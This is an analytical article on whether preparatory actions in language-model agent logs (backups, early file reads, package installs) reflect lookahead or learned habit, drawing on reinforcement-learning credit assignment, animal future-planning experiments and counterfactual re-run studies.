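The copy gets a total credit of about 2.45, the same as the step that fixed the bug in those two runs, although the copy did nothing. If one of the failed runs had also begun with a copy, the total would still have been 1.63. If all five runs had, the total would have been zero (assuming that each step carries the same weight). So once every run begins with the same useless step, this kind of training no longer makes that step more or less likely.

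The backup was lucky in this group. Over many groups, a first step that doesn't affect success should get about as much blame as credit, while a backup that sometimes rescues a run should get more credit than blame. Whole-run credit can therefore identify useful preparation, though noisily. This makes the problem for premise 2 worse, because training can produce preparation that is both reliable and useful. The copy becomes more likely because it helped in past runs, and the update doesn't require the agent to represent a failed edit the next time it makes a copy. This fits the account of habit in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, in which people respond to past rewards rather than current goals.

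A pass/fail reward also does little to remove steps that are merely unnecessary. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that such a reward scores an efficient success the same as one full of redundant reads and test runs. In the ALFWorld household, successful runs averaged 11.26 steps for agents that Wen and colleagues trained with GRPO, and 7.91 for agents trained with their own method, which penalizes redundant steps. Some of the extra steps would probably look like care in a log.

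Whole-run credit can also discourage good preparation. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied small models learning to solve problems with tools. The models tended to retry failed tool calls, and retries were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer. As a result, tool calls, including those that had worked, received more blame than credit overall in most training batches. As training continued, the models used tools about as often, but a smaller share of their calls ran successfully. Training could discourage backups in the same way if an agent mostly makes them after something has gone wrong.

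*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that this kind of training can attach an action to an irrelevant cue. The team trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for Python. They marked all the factual questions with a line that looked like a reference to a web index, then added the same line to grade-school math problems, where a search doesn't help. The search rate was 0.9 percent without the line and 40.1 percent with it. For agents that had never seen the line in training, adding it raised the rate by only 1.4 points. In another training run, the cue was an ordinary instruction about how to format the answer, and it raised the search rate on harder math problems from 1.7 to 23.4 percent.

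The unnecessary searches barely lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems (83.0 percent with the line and 84.4 percent without), so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage them. The effect disappeared when Yang and colleagues added a penalty for tool calls that another model judged unnecessary.

Not every cue produced a habit. Lines suggesting programming, which had been attached to the math problems, led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. The agents had made little progress on math during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. If that holds more generally, competent agents are the most likely to have such habits. These were short question-answering tasks, though, and a needless search is not quite the same as a useful preparation with a long payoff lag. The experiment shows that an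 agent can fetch information it has no use for, which is one of the things premise 2 rules out.

Instructions are a simpler source of preparatory actions. If the scaffold's prompt includes an instruction to copy every configuration file before changing it, the agent may make the copy just to follow that instruction. This takes a little foresight, since the agent has to register that an edit is coming. But the agent doesn't have to represent restoring the file after a bad edit, which is the purpose of the copy. Removing the instruction wouldn't settle whether the agent looks ahead to that outcome, because an agent may follow its trained workflow when the prompt contains no plan.

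Finally, if the scaffold automatically saves a checkpoint before each edit, the model didn't choose to save it, so neither lookahead nor habit explains the action. Readers can easily rule this out if the log records which program issued each command. Without that record, they can easily mistake the scaffold's checkpoints for the model's.

### Stored predictions

So far, habit has meant a direct link from a cue to an action. Researchers who study learning have described several more flexible mechanisms that still don't involve working through future steps at the moment of choice.

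Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from stored answers to particular questions. The simplest stored answer is a single number for how much reward usually follows an action. A richer one is the successor representation, which stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each later state:

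M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t · 1(s_{t+1} = s′) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

Here s is the present state, a the action, and s′ a possible later state. The term 1(…) equals one when the agent is in s′ and zero otherwise, and γ is a number below one that gives distant visits less weight. To value an action, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward R for that state and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

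The agent doesn't simulate anything when it chooses. It learned M from past runs and only has to look it up.

Suppose the agent's stored figure for reaching the state "the time test runs" is 0.8 if it installs the clock-faking package and 0.3 if it doesn't. Reaching that state has a reward of 1, and the effort of installing subtracts 0.1. Installing is then worth 0.7 and skipping it 0.3, so the agent installs the package. If the user now says that the time test no longer matters, the reward drops to zero. Installing is then worth −0.1 and skipping it 0, so the agent immediately stops installing the package. An agent that had stored only the totals, 0.7 and 0.3, would keep installing it until it had corrected them from new runs.

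Suppose instead that the user still wants the test but mentions that the package is already installed. Skipping the installation would now lead to a working test, but the stored figure is still 0.3, so the agent will keep installing the package until experience corrects the figure. An agent with a predictive model could work out immediately that the installation is unnecessary. An agent that uses the successor representation adapts quickly when the value of an outcome changes, but not when the actions needed to reach it change. A devaluation test, which makes the later outcome worthless, would therefore not distinguish this agent from one that plans.

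Such an agent looks ahead in the sense that matters for premise 2, because something in its computation represents the working test and influences its choice. It doesn't plan, though, if planning means working out what would follow from each option. Anyone who infers lookahead from a preparatory action should therefore say which of these they mean.

### Habits with rich cues

A habit can also look like planning without representing any later state, if its cues are informative enough. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed this with simulated agents on the two-step task, a common test for planning in people and animals. In their simplified version, the agent chooses A or B. A leads to place *a* 80 percent of the time and otherwise to place *b*, while B leads to *b* 80 percent of the time and otherwise to *a*. One place gives a reward 80 percent of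 the time and the other 20 percent, and these reward rates swap every 50 trials.

The informative trials are those where the agent chooses A, lands in *b* by chance, and gets a reward. An agent acting on simple habit then repeats A, because A came before the reward. An agent that plans switches to B, because B usually leads to *b*. Researchers have treated this switch as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues built an agent that makes the switch without planning. It learns a fixed response to each of the four possible results of the last trial: choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. It never predicts where an action will lead. This agent earned more than the simple habits, but a more detailed analysis distinguished it from a planning agent because only the most recent trial affected its choices.

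A more sophisticated agent used several recent rewards to estimate which place was currently better, then applied a fixed rule. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked almost the same. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting mathematical models to the choices, but they had 10 sessions of 10,000 trials each and expected this to be harder with real subjects. They also suggested reversing which action leads to which place, because a fixed rule of this kind then stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* later did this.

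Akam and colleagues doubted that such habits explain most results from people, who typically do about 200 trials after hearing how the task works. They were more concerned about animals with long training. Language-model agents also have long training, and their cues can draw on the whole context, which holds far more information than the location of the last reward. For example, the cue for reading the newest migration file could be a request to change a database field, together with a migrations folder that the agent has listed but not opened. An agent with this habit would read the file before writing a migration but not before fixing a typo, so it would appear to foresee when it would need the file.

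An agent can also use lookahead to choose a routine and habit to carry it out. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) tested the idea that a goal-directed process can select a whole habitual sequence of actions. In the invented log, the agent might decide to write a migration because it represents the result the user wants, and then read the old file only because its migration routine begins that way.

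### Flexible habits and learned planning

A defender of lookahead can reply that a habit with rich enough cues is hardly an alternative to planning, and that it may be pedantic to insist on the difference if an agent prepares correctly in nearly every situation. Akam and colleagues themselves think the distinction is better seen as a spectrum. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* (2016) found a mixture of the two in people, who, in a three-step task, simulated the future to some depth and then used habitual values for whatever lay beyond it.

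This reply is right about the categories, but it doesn't justify inferring lookahead from a log. Two agents at different points on the spectrum can behave identically in routine work and differently once the route to the outcome changes. If the difference is one of degree, "the agent looks ahead" is too vague. One has to say how many steps ahead it looks and which changes in the situation it would adjust to.

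A stronger reply is that training may produce lookahead. Rewarding whole runs selects for whatever works, and in some environments planning works best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure. Yet Bush and colleagues could read its future moves and pushes from its internal activity, watch it drop routes that wouldn't work, and change its behavior by altering the plan. Its planning resembled a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

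So an agent that learned its preparation from rewards can still be looking ahead. The same is true of one that learned by imitation, since the best way to predict a planner's next action may be to work out its goal. Sokoban favors lookahead, however, because its levels vary and the right first push often depends on what has to happen many moves later. Fixed responses to familiar patterns won't get a player very far. Installing a package that a test file imports, by contrast, is nearly always a good idea, so a habit is enough.

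Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for some actions than for others. It is weak for the copy of the settings file, which a careful agent might make before any such edit. But suppose an agent is about to run an unfamiliar cleanup script. The agent reads the script, finds that it deletes old logs, and copies the one log it will need for a report an hour later. A general habit of making backups might have led the agent to copy the whole folder or the settings file, but it is much harder to think of a habit that would have picked out that one log.

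## Experiments that separate habit from lookahead

Lookahead is a reasonable guess when no obvious habit would have led an agent to copy the one log it needed. To test this, a researcher has to change something that matters under only one of the two explanations, habit or lookahead, and see whether the agent still prepares. Psychologists have worked on the same problem with animals for decades. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley point out in *Instinct vs. Insight* (2022) that even a young squirrel that has never lived through a winter stores food. The storing therefore can't depend on remembering a hungry winter.

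### Storing breakfast and saving tools

An animal that stores food while it is hungry may simply be acting on its hunger. Many researchers therefore adopted the stricter criterion that the animal must prepare for a need it doesn't feel at the time. The criterion comes from the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can set aside their current motivation and act for a future need. If a monkey fetches water just after drinking its fill, current thirst can't explain the behavior, but a representation of its future thirst might. According to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail tests of this kind, while squirrel monkeys and two species of jay have passed.

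An error message plays a role for a language-model agent similar to that of hunger for an animal. An agent that installs a package after a test has failed without it is responding to a present need. In the invented log, the agent installed the clock-faking package before any test had failed, so it would meet the criterion, as the squirrel does. The criterion rules out a present need as the cause, but not instinct or habit, because any cue that usually comes before the need can trigger either.

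In 2007 Raby and colleagues also ruled out simple habits in an experiment with western scrub-jays, which hide food. *Time in mind* reports that eight birds learned that one of two bedrooms reliably provided breakfast and the other did not. During this phase their only food was powder, which they couldn't hide, so they couldn't learn from rewards where to hide food. Then, on a single evening, they unexpectedly received whole food items. On average, they hid about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other.

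These birds might have followed a rule such as "hide food where you have gone hungry." *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment that makes this less likely. The jays now got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and kibble in the other, and they preferred to hide each food in the room where it would be missing. Still, jays are specialist hoarders and might have an inborn tendency to even out their supplies. Canada jays did not show the breakfast-room pattern, and some research on future needs in animals has failed to replicate.

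Experiments with tools avoid the problem of hoarding instincts. Mulcahy and Call, in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between a suitable tool and three useless objects. The ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it left behind. An hour later the ape could return and use the tool if it had brought it along. The apes saved suitable tools more often than the baseline rate, and did so again when the wait was 14 hours. Bräuer and Call, in *Apes produce tools for future use* (2015), gave apes tasks that required eight tools, one tool or none. The apes made tools in advance mainly when they would need them.

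The best-known study of this kind is *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017). It tested five ravens, which don't normally use tools or trade. The birds learned to open a box with a stone, to exchange a bottle cap for food, and that certain other objects were useless. Later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones, but had to wait 15 minutes before using their choice. They chose the bottle cap 143 times out of 144. When they had to wait 17 hours overnight, they chose and later used the right object in about nine trials out of ten.

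Kabadayi and Osvath then added to the tray a small piece of food that the birds could eat immediately. The ravens passed it up for the stone in 73.8 percent of trials and for the cap in 73.2 percent. When they could use the object without a delay, they passed up the food every time. Kabadayi and Osvath inferred that the ravens took the delay into account, since an object with a fixed value should be equally attractive with or without a delay. They also argued that habit could not explain the results, because the birds had chosen the useful object in all eight of their first trials.

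### A tool that has become valuable

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf replied in 2017 that there might be a simpler explanation. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes the general worry that an animal may choose an object because the object is already valuable to it, without imagining any future use. Before its first test, each raven had already traded the bottle cap for food 35 times, although it had never had to save the cap. *Great apes can defer exchange*, an earlier study of apes trading tokens, had acknowledged the same problem with its own results.

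Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned the objection into a model. Suppose that an animal in situation S does B and ends up in situation S′. The model keeps two stored values, v for doing B in situation S and w for being in situation S at all, and updates them after each experience:

Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, positive for food and zero for a stone, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set the value of good food to 6 and α to 0.2. If w starts at zero, the first rewarded trial raises the value of being at the box to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the next trial the stone, which leads to the box, gains a value of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Value spreads backward in this way until the stone is worth nearly as much as the food.

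At Lind's settings, the model picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the option's value. Once taking the stone is worth about 6, the model chooses it over a small piece of food worth 2 about 98 percent of the time if these are the only options. The model does this without simulating the next 15 minutes, even though the choice looks like self-control in the service of a plan.

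Lind ran the model through both studies with 500 simulated animals. The model reproduced the ravens' lower score when they had to wait and their near-perfect score when they didn't, because without a wait every correct choice led directly to food. It scored worse on the apes' version than on the ravens', as the real animals had, because the apes got less training. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. The worst fit was a control in which two new apes got food for bringing the tool back, without having to use it. They brought back a suitable tool only 2 times out of 16. Mulcahy and Call had taken this poor result as evidence that the other apes were planning, but Lind suggests that the link between tool and food was less clear in the control.

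When Lind removed w, the model could no longer reproduce the results of either study, because nothing rewards the animal at the moment it takes the tool. The results are therefore good evidence against the simplest kind of habit, but not against stored values. Lind concludes only that we cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation.

Taylor and Suddendorf, two of the critics, later worked on a better test with Clayton, from the scrub-jay team. In this study, Boeckle and colleagues made sure that each tool had a history of success. New Caledonian crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned a routine with the tube alone, in which they saw it, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to it ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw the platform or the dispenser instead. The stick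 had brought the most rewards during the tube routine, so stored value alone would have favored it. Three of the four crows chose the right tool in nine, seven and seven of ten trials, and the fourth did so in three, compared with two expected by chance.

Boeckle and colleagues say they can't completely rule out association even here, because seeing the platform might have called the stone to mind and this effect might have lasted five minutes. They suggest that future experimenters remove or destroy the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow that takes the stone because it has just seen the platform should still take it, while one that expects to use the stone should take the piece of apple on the tray instead.

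Researchers who test language-model agents, unlike those who test crows, can restore the same situation and give the agent its first trial a hundred times. But they rarely know how many rewarded trials the agent had before the test. Kabadayi and Osvath could report the 35 earlier exchanges, whereas the developers of a commercial agent may not know how often it made a backup during training.

### Making the outcome worthless

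The standard laboratory test for habit is outcome devaluation. An animal or person first learns an action that earns some outcome. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless and checks whether the action stops, as a goal-directed action would, or continues, as a habit would. The action must not produce the outcome during this check. Otherwise, the subject would learn from the disappointing results, and even a habit would fade. For this reason, Lind recommends testing without the outcome in studies of planning.

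A failure to stop can have causes other than habit. *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes that they knew had become worthless. Their habits may have been too strong, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so their goal-directed control may have been weak instead. Similarly, an agent that installs a package after the user has cancelled the test may be acting from habit, or it may never have connected the package with the test. The researcher should therefore ask a separate copy of the agent which later step needs the package.

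Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents, which has not yet been run. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent to give certain responses for a reward, one briefly and the other for much longer. In a separate phase, they would set the reward to zero or tell both copies that the outcome is now worthless, then test them without feedback. If long training creates habits, only the copy trained longer should keep responding. Because simple tasks can be solved in many ways, Schulz and Scheuber would rely most on a further step, in which researchers suppress the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. This step is possible only if researchers can find such a part.

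Existing experiments answer related questions rather than this one. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues had models stack blocks after measuring them with a noisy instrument. They compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it showed on separate subtasks. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger job. But an agent with excellent habits would get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues mention devaluation among the tests used on people, and concede that one of their additional metrics, the number of repeated measurements, can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behavior.

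### Guaranteeing the outcome in another way

Devaluation removes the value of the outcome. Another experiment keeps the outcome valuable but makes the action unnecessary. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) formally defines intention using this idea. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would remove the agent's reason for acting as it does.

Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and U the agent's utility, a number for how well the result serves its goals. In simplified form, the agent follows π rather than π′ in order to bring about the outcome O if

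E[U | π] > E[U | π′], but E[U | π′, O guaranteed] ≥ E[U | π].

The full definition also requires that O contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise an agent would count as intending everything that happens to accompany what it wants.

In the earlier example, installing the clock-faking package was worth 0.7 (a 0.8 chance of a running test, minus 0.1 for the effort) and skipping it was worth 0.3. If the package is certain to be available anyway, skipping is worth 0.8, so the agent has no reason to install it. By this definition, the agent installed the package in order to have it available. The installation also adds a line to the package manager's records, but that line is a side effect, because skipping would still be worth 0.3 even if the line were guaranteed.

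Ward and colleagues used their definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from behavior. A researcher can use the definition to decide what to change in an experiment, but it doesn't establish how the agent chooses. An agent with the habit "install any imported package that isn't on the installed list" would also stop installing the package once it was on the list. To make this explanation less likely, the researcher has to guarantee the outcome in several ways, including some the agent is unlikely to have seen before.

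### Five tests for agent logs

The animal experiments and the formal definition suggest five changes that a researcher can make before letting an agent continue. The examples below use the invented log.

| Test | Change | Habit predicts | Lookahead predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the precondition | The agent learns that the clock-faking package is already installed | It installs the package anyway | It doesn't install the package |
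| Cancel the later step | The user says that nobody will run the time-display test | It still installs the package | It doesn't install the package |
| Announce an unfamiliar later need | The user says that the file-reading tool will stop working after step 5 | It leaves the settings file until it is about to edit it, then can't read it | It reads the settings file before step 5 |
| Vary the risk | The edit either could or could not stop the application from starting | It makes a copy equally often | It makes a copy more often before the risky edit |
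| Make the usual routine harmful | A notice says that the server publishes every backup file in the folder | It makes the copy as usual | It skips the copy or saves it elsewhere |

Supplying the precondition, such as a package, can give a different result from cancelling the later step that needs it. An agent that relies on a successor representation would adjust to the cancellation but not to the supplied package.

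When the user cancels the time-display test, the file that imports the package has to stay in place. If the researcher deletes that file, the cue disappears along with the need, and habit and lookahead both predict that the agent won't install the package. The preparation must also take noticeable time or effort. A package manager needs only a second to report that a package is already installed, so an agent that looks ahead may run the command just to be sure.

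Telling an agent that a tool will stop working can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to whether it will need the tool. The agent may start to hurry, or read every file it can find. A good control is to announce the loss of a tool that the task doesn't require. If the agent is looking ahead, it should read the settings file early only when told that it will lose the file reader.

Varying the risk of an edit is the easiest test to misread. A one-second copy that could save an hour's work is worth making whether the risk is 20 percent or 1 percent, so an agent that looks ahead would make it at both levels, as would an agent with a fixed habit. The test can distinguish the two agents only if the copy is worth the time it takes at one level of risk and not at the other.

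Suddendorf and colleagues describe two dolphins, Bob and Toby, that learned to drop a weight into a box and then push in a stick to get a fish. A door closed about 15 seconds after the weight dropped. When the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins still dropped the weight first, found the door shut when they returned with the stick, and eventually gave up. They never fetched the stick first. Their failure fits habit, but they may also have looked ahead and misjudged the time. An agent that still makes a backup after backups become harmful may likewise have looked ahead without knowing about the harm, so a researcher should check that the agent has read and understood the notice.

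Finally, only the agent's first choice after the change should count. A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed during a run, but each result goes into its context and can affect later choices. An agent that tries to read a file, gets an error and then changes its approach may just be reacting to the error.

### An invented experiment with backups

The following numbers are invented. A researcher restores a coding agent to the point just before it edits a settings file, then varies the risk of the edit and whether the project has version control, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. The edit is either safe or risky, meaning that a mistake would stop the application from starting. The researcher runs the agent 40 times in each of the four situations and counts the runs in which it copies the file before editing it.

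| | No version control | Version control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky edit | 34 of 40 (85%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 55 points |
| Safe edit | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 5 points | |

The average effect of missing version control is (55 + 50)/2 = 52.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 39 to 66. The average effect of risk is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points, with an interval of roughly −6 to 21. The agent clearly responds to missing version control. It responds little, if at all, to risk, although 160 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of risk.

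These results rule out a habit of copying every settings file before an edit, because the agent makes far fewer copies when it could get the old version back anyway. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, we would expect this drop if the copies serve to make recovery possible. But a slightly more complex habit would produce the same results. Careful programmers make copies by hand mostly in projects without version control, so the agent could have learned to copy files when it sees no version-control folder.

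Copying a settings file takes only a moment, so an agent that looks ahead may reasonably do it even before an edit that is probably safe, in case something goes wrong. The weak effect of risk would therefore favor habit only if copying took noticeable time or effort.

A second experiment could make copying slow. Suppose an agent is about to change a large database that takes 20 minutes to copy and three hours to rebuild. At a 20 percent risk of ruining it, the expected loss is 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes, so the copy is worth making. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is about 11 seconds, and the copy is a waste of time. The experiment would vary both this risk and whether the database has some other means of recovery. An agent that looks ahead should make many copies in only one of the four resulting situations, when the change is risky and there is no other means of recovery. This would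 appear as a large statistical interaction between the two factors. In the first experiment, the interaction was only 55 − 50 = 5 points, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way.

The researcher could also replace version control with a newly built storage system that has an invented name. A note might tell the agent that the system keeps every file as it was an hour ago, and give the command to restore them. The agent will keep making copies if its cue is a missing version-control folder, but should mostly stop if it makes them because it would otherwise be unable to restore the files.

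### Whether training has covered the tests

The main objection to these tests is that the agent may have seen similar situations in training. Internet text includes advice to save what you need before a service shuts down and not to leave backups where the public can read them. During reinforcement learning, the agent may also have lost reward for installing packages it already had. It could then pass all five tests by responding to learned cues, much as Lind's simulated ravens did when they saved their stones.

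Testing novel combinations addresses part of this objection. Boeckle and colleagues' crows knew each tool and each apparatus, but had never had to choose the stone five minutes after seeing the platform. Similarly, a researcher can combine a familiar kind of preparation with an unfamiliar reason for it. Ten kinds of later need, ten ways of preparing and ten reasons why preparing might be unnecessary give 1,000 combinations, and training is unlikely to have included them all.

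However, a habit can cover combinations that never occurred in training, because networks generalize. A broad rule such as "get whatever is about to become unavailable" would apply to many of them. Controls can expose a rule this broad, because it would also make the agent collect things it has no use for. To also pass the controls, the rule would have to pick out what the particular task will need later. The agent would then meet the definition of lookahead, because its computation would represent the later need and that representation would influence its choice. This would leave open how many steps ahead the agent looks and whether it works through the steps in between.

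Schulz and Scheuber suggest another check for experiments in which a text changes a model's behavior. Models from other developers read the same text and predict how the first model's behavior will change. If they predict correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a real change of state from a continuation of familiar text. When Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study of "anxiety" in GPT-4, three outside models correctly predicted that GPT-4's anxiety score would rise after stories of trauma and fall after relaxation exercises.

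This check is too strict for preparation. Whether or not the agent looks ahead, other models could probably predict that a sensible agent will read a file before the file reader stops working. Schulz and Scheuber note that a correct forecast doesn't show that the process is absent. A wrong forecast would be more interesting, because it would suggest that the agent's behavior wasn't just what familiar text would lead one to expect.

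A better approach is to train a small agent on tasks that leave out certain combinations and then test it on those combinations, much as Yang and colleagues controlled which cue appeared with which tool. Researchers would then know what the agent had practiced since its initial training on text. The drawback is that a small agent may rely on habit where a large one looks ahead.

Because the training data of commercial agents are mostly secret, tests with novel combinations can make habit less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose that an agent with lookahead would pass a new test 90 percent of the time and an agent with habits would pass 30 percent of the time. One pass multiplies the odds of lookahead by three, and five independent passes multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. But if one general rule from training would cover all five tests, the passes are not independent, and together they may provide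 little more evidence than one pass.

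## Fetching information before it is needed

An agent can easily pick up information before it needs it, even without foresight. Every file it opens and every search it runs adds text to its context, and some of that text may matter many steps later.

In the invented log, the agent learns from its search at step 3 that a test file imports the clock-faking package, and it installs the package at step 4, so this is reading for the next step. At step 2 the agent reads for a later step, because it uses the old migration file only when it writes a new one seven steps later. Suppose the search at step 3 had also turned up a comment about the database section of the settings file, and the agent relied on this comment at step 8. That would be broad reading that happened to help, because the search had an immediate use and nobody could have expected the comment. Only the reading at step 2 is preparatory,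 but in both cases the log records text that enters the context early and affects an action much later.

### How often broad reading helps by chance

Suppose a project has 40 files and an agent opens 12 of them at random before its first edit. If the task turns out to need three particular files, the chance that the agent has already opened at least one of them is

1 − (28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.67.

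An agent with no idea what it will need would therefore seem to have prepared in two runs out of three.

Real agents do better than this because they search for words from the request and open the files that match. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three coding agents' fixes with the reference fixes for the same bugs. Even in failed runs, the agents changed the right files 72 to 81 percent of the time. An agent this good at finding relevant files will often read a file before needing it, whether or not the agent represented the later step.

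Early reads of a file are evidence of anticipation only if they happen more often than the base rate, which is how often the same agent reads the file when it sees the same cues but has no later use for it. Suppose an agent reads the newest migration early in 80 percent of runs that need a new migration, and in 70 percent of runs where the request mentions the database but the database's structure stays the same. Anticipation would then explain a difference of only ten percentage points.

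### Deleting one document at a time

The most direct measurements of the value of early reading come from re-runs. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two articles. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could search up to four times, with each search adding up to ten passages to its context.

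To answer one question, an agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returned a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent included her name in its next query and found the party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "bridge evidence" for documents like the first passage, which are useless on their own for answering the question but supply something the agent needs to search for.

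To find out how common they are, the researchers took 1,000 questions and deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time. After each deletion the agent continued from that step. This gave 23,322 observations, not counting runs that ended after a single turn. The researchers compared each re-run with the original in three ways:

Δ_answer = F1(original) − F1(re-run)

Δ_query = nDCG(original) − nDCG(re-run)

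Δ_effort = turns(re-run) − turns(original)

F1 measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, and nDCG measures how highly the agent's next search ranks the passages that the question requires. Both run from 0 to 1. All three differences are positive if the document helped. The researchers then rescaled them and added them up:

CTU = (Δ_answer + 1)/2 + (Δ_query + 1)/2 + (Δ_effort + 2)/5

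CTU stands for counterfactual trajectory utility. A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a document counts as helpful to the run if it scores above 1.4. For each document, the researchers also checked whether it improved the answer of a model that saw only that document and the question.

| | Helped the run | Did not help the run |
|---|---|---|
| Useful alone | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
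| Useless alone | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

By this measure, 35.7 percent of the documents were bridge evidence. This figure adds little information because so few documents were useful alone. About 36.85 percent of all documents helped the run, and 96.7 percent were useless alone. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, if the two properties were independent, 0.3685 × 0.967 ≈ 35.6 percent of documents would have both.

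A second measure of how useful a document was on its own combined two relevance scores from the search system. Of the 9,600 documents on which the two scores agreed, 27.2 percent scored low but helped the run. Almost the same figure, 27.1 percent, would again be expected by chance. Both results therefore depend on the finding that a little over a third of documents helped the run.

Noise may have affected that finding. The researchers set the temperature to 0, turned off sampling and used the same hardware throughout, but they don't report control runs in which they deleted nothing or deleted only passages that shouldn't matter. In Sam-Bodden's coding experiment, outcomes varied between runs with identical prompts at a temperature of 0. Here each deletion also shortened the prompt, which can itself change what an agent does.

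Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect such noise to matter little over tens of thousands of observations. This is reasonable for an average, where random gains and losses cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a count of documents above a cutoff. Suppose no document mattered, but 70 percent of deletions changed the run by chance, half for the better and half for the worse. Then 35 percent of documents would count as helpful.

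The averages suggest that gains and losses roughly balanced. On average, deleting a document raised the answer score by 0.02 and the next query's score by 0.05, and added 0.13 turns. The average CTU was 1.391, slightly below the value that indicates no effect. The cutoff is also easy to meet, because a document counts as helpful if deleting it adds one turn and changes nothing else. Some passages surely mattered, as the one about Lingle seems to have done, but the experiment doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

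Even an exact estimate would reveal little about lookahead. In the Lingle example the payoff lag is a single turn, and no lag could be longer than a few turns when the agent can search only four times. The agent also chose only the query, and the search system selected the ten passages to return. The usefulness of one of those passages is therefore not evidence of foresight, although the query itself might be. To study the agent's choice, a researcher would have to replace the whole query and then ask whether the agent would still have written the original if the answer had no later use.

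The researchers also tested their explanation that bridge documents work by supplying names for the next query. Names that appeared mostly in relevant passages turned up in the agent's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names that appeared only in irrelevant passages. This is good evidence that the agent picks out useful names. But names from bridge documents reached the next query less often (3.2 percent) than names from documents with neither kind of usefulness (4.5 percent), although this comparison used a stricter cutoff of 1.6. The explanation fits the Lingle example, but it is unclear whether it fits most of the other documents in the same cell.

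The share of bridge documents rises from 22.3 percent when the re-run takes two turns to 41.6 percent when it takes four. Extra turns in the re-run also raise the CTU score, which is enough to produce the whole trend, so the researchers reject it as evidence of preparation over longer runs.

### What a coding agent holds when it edits

Coding tasks take many more steps than these searches, so more time passes between reading something and using it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, built a benchmark called TraceBench that compares what a coding agent has in its context with what it needs. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks that each update a software project from one version to the next, and examined the context at 403 points, each just before a burst of edits. On average, 73.4 percent of the tokens in the context were unneeded, and 58.5 percent of the tokens the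 agent needed were missing.

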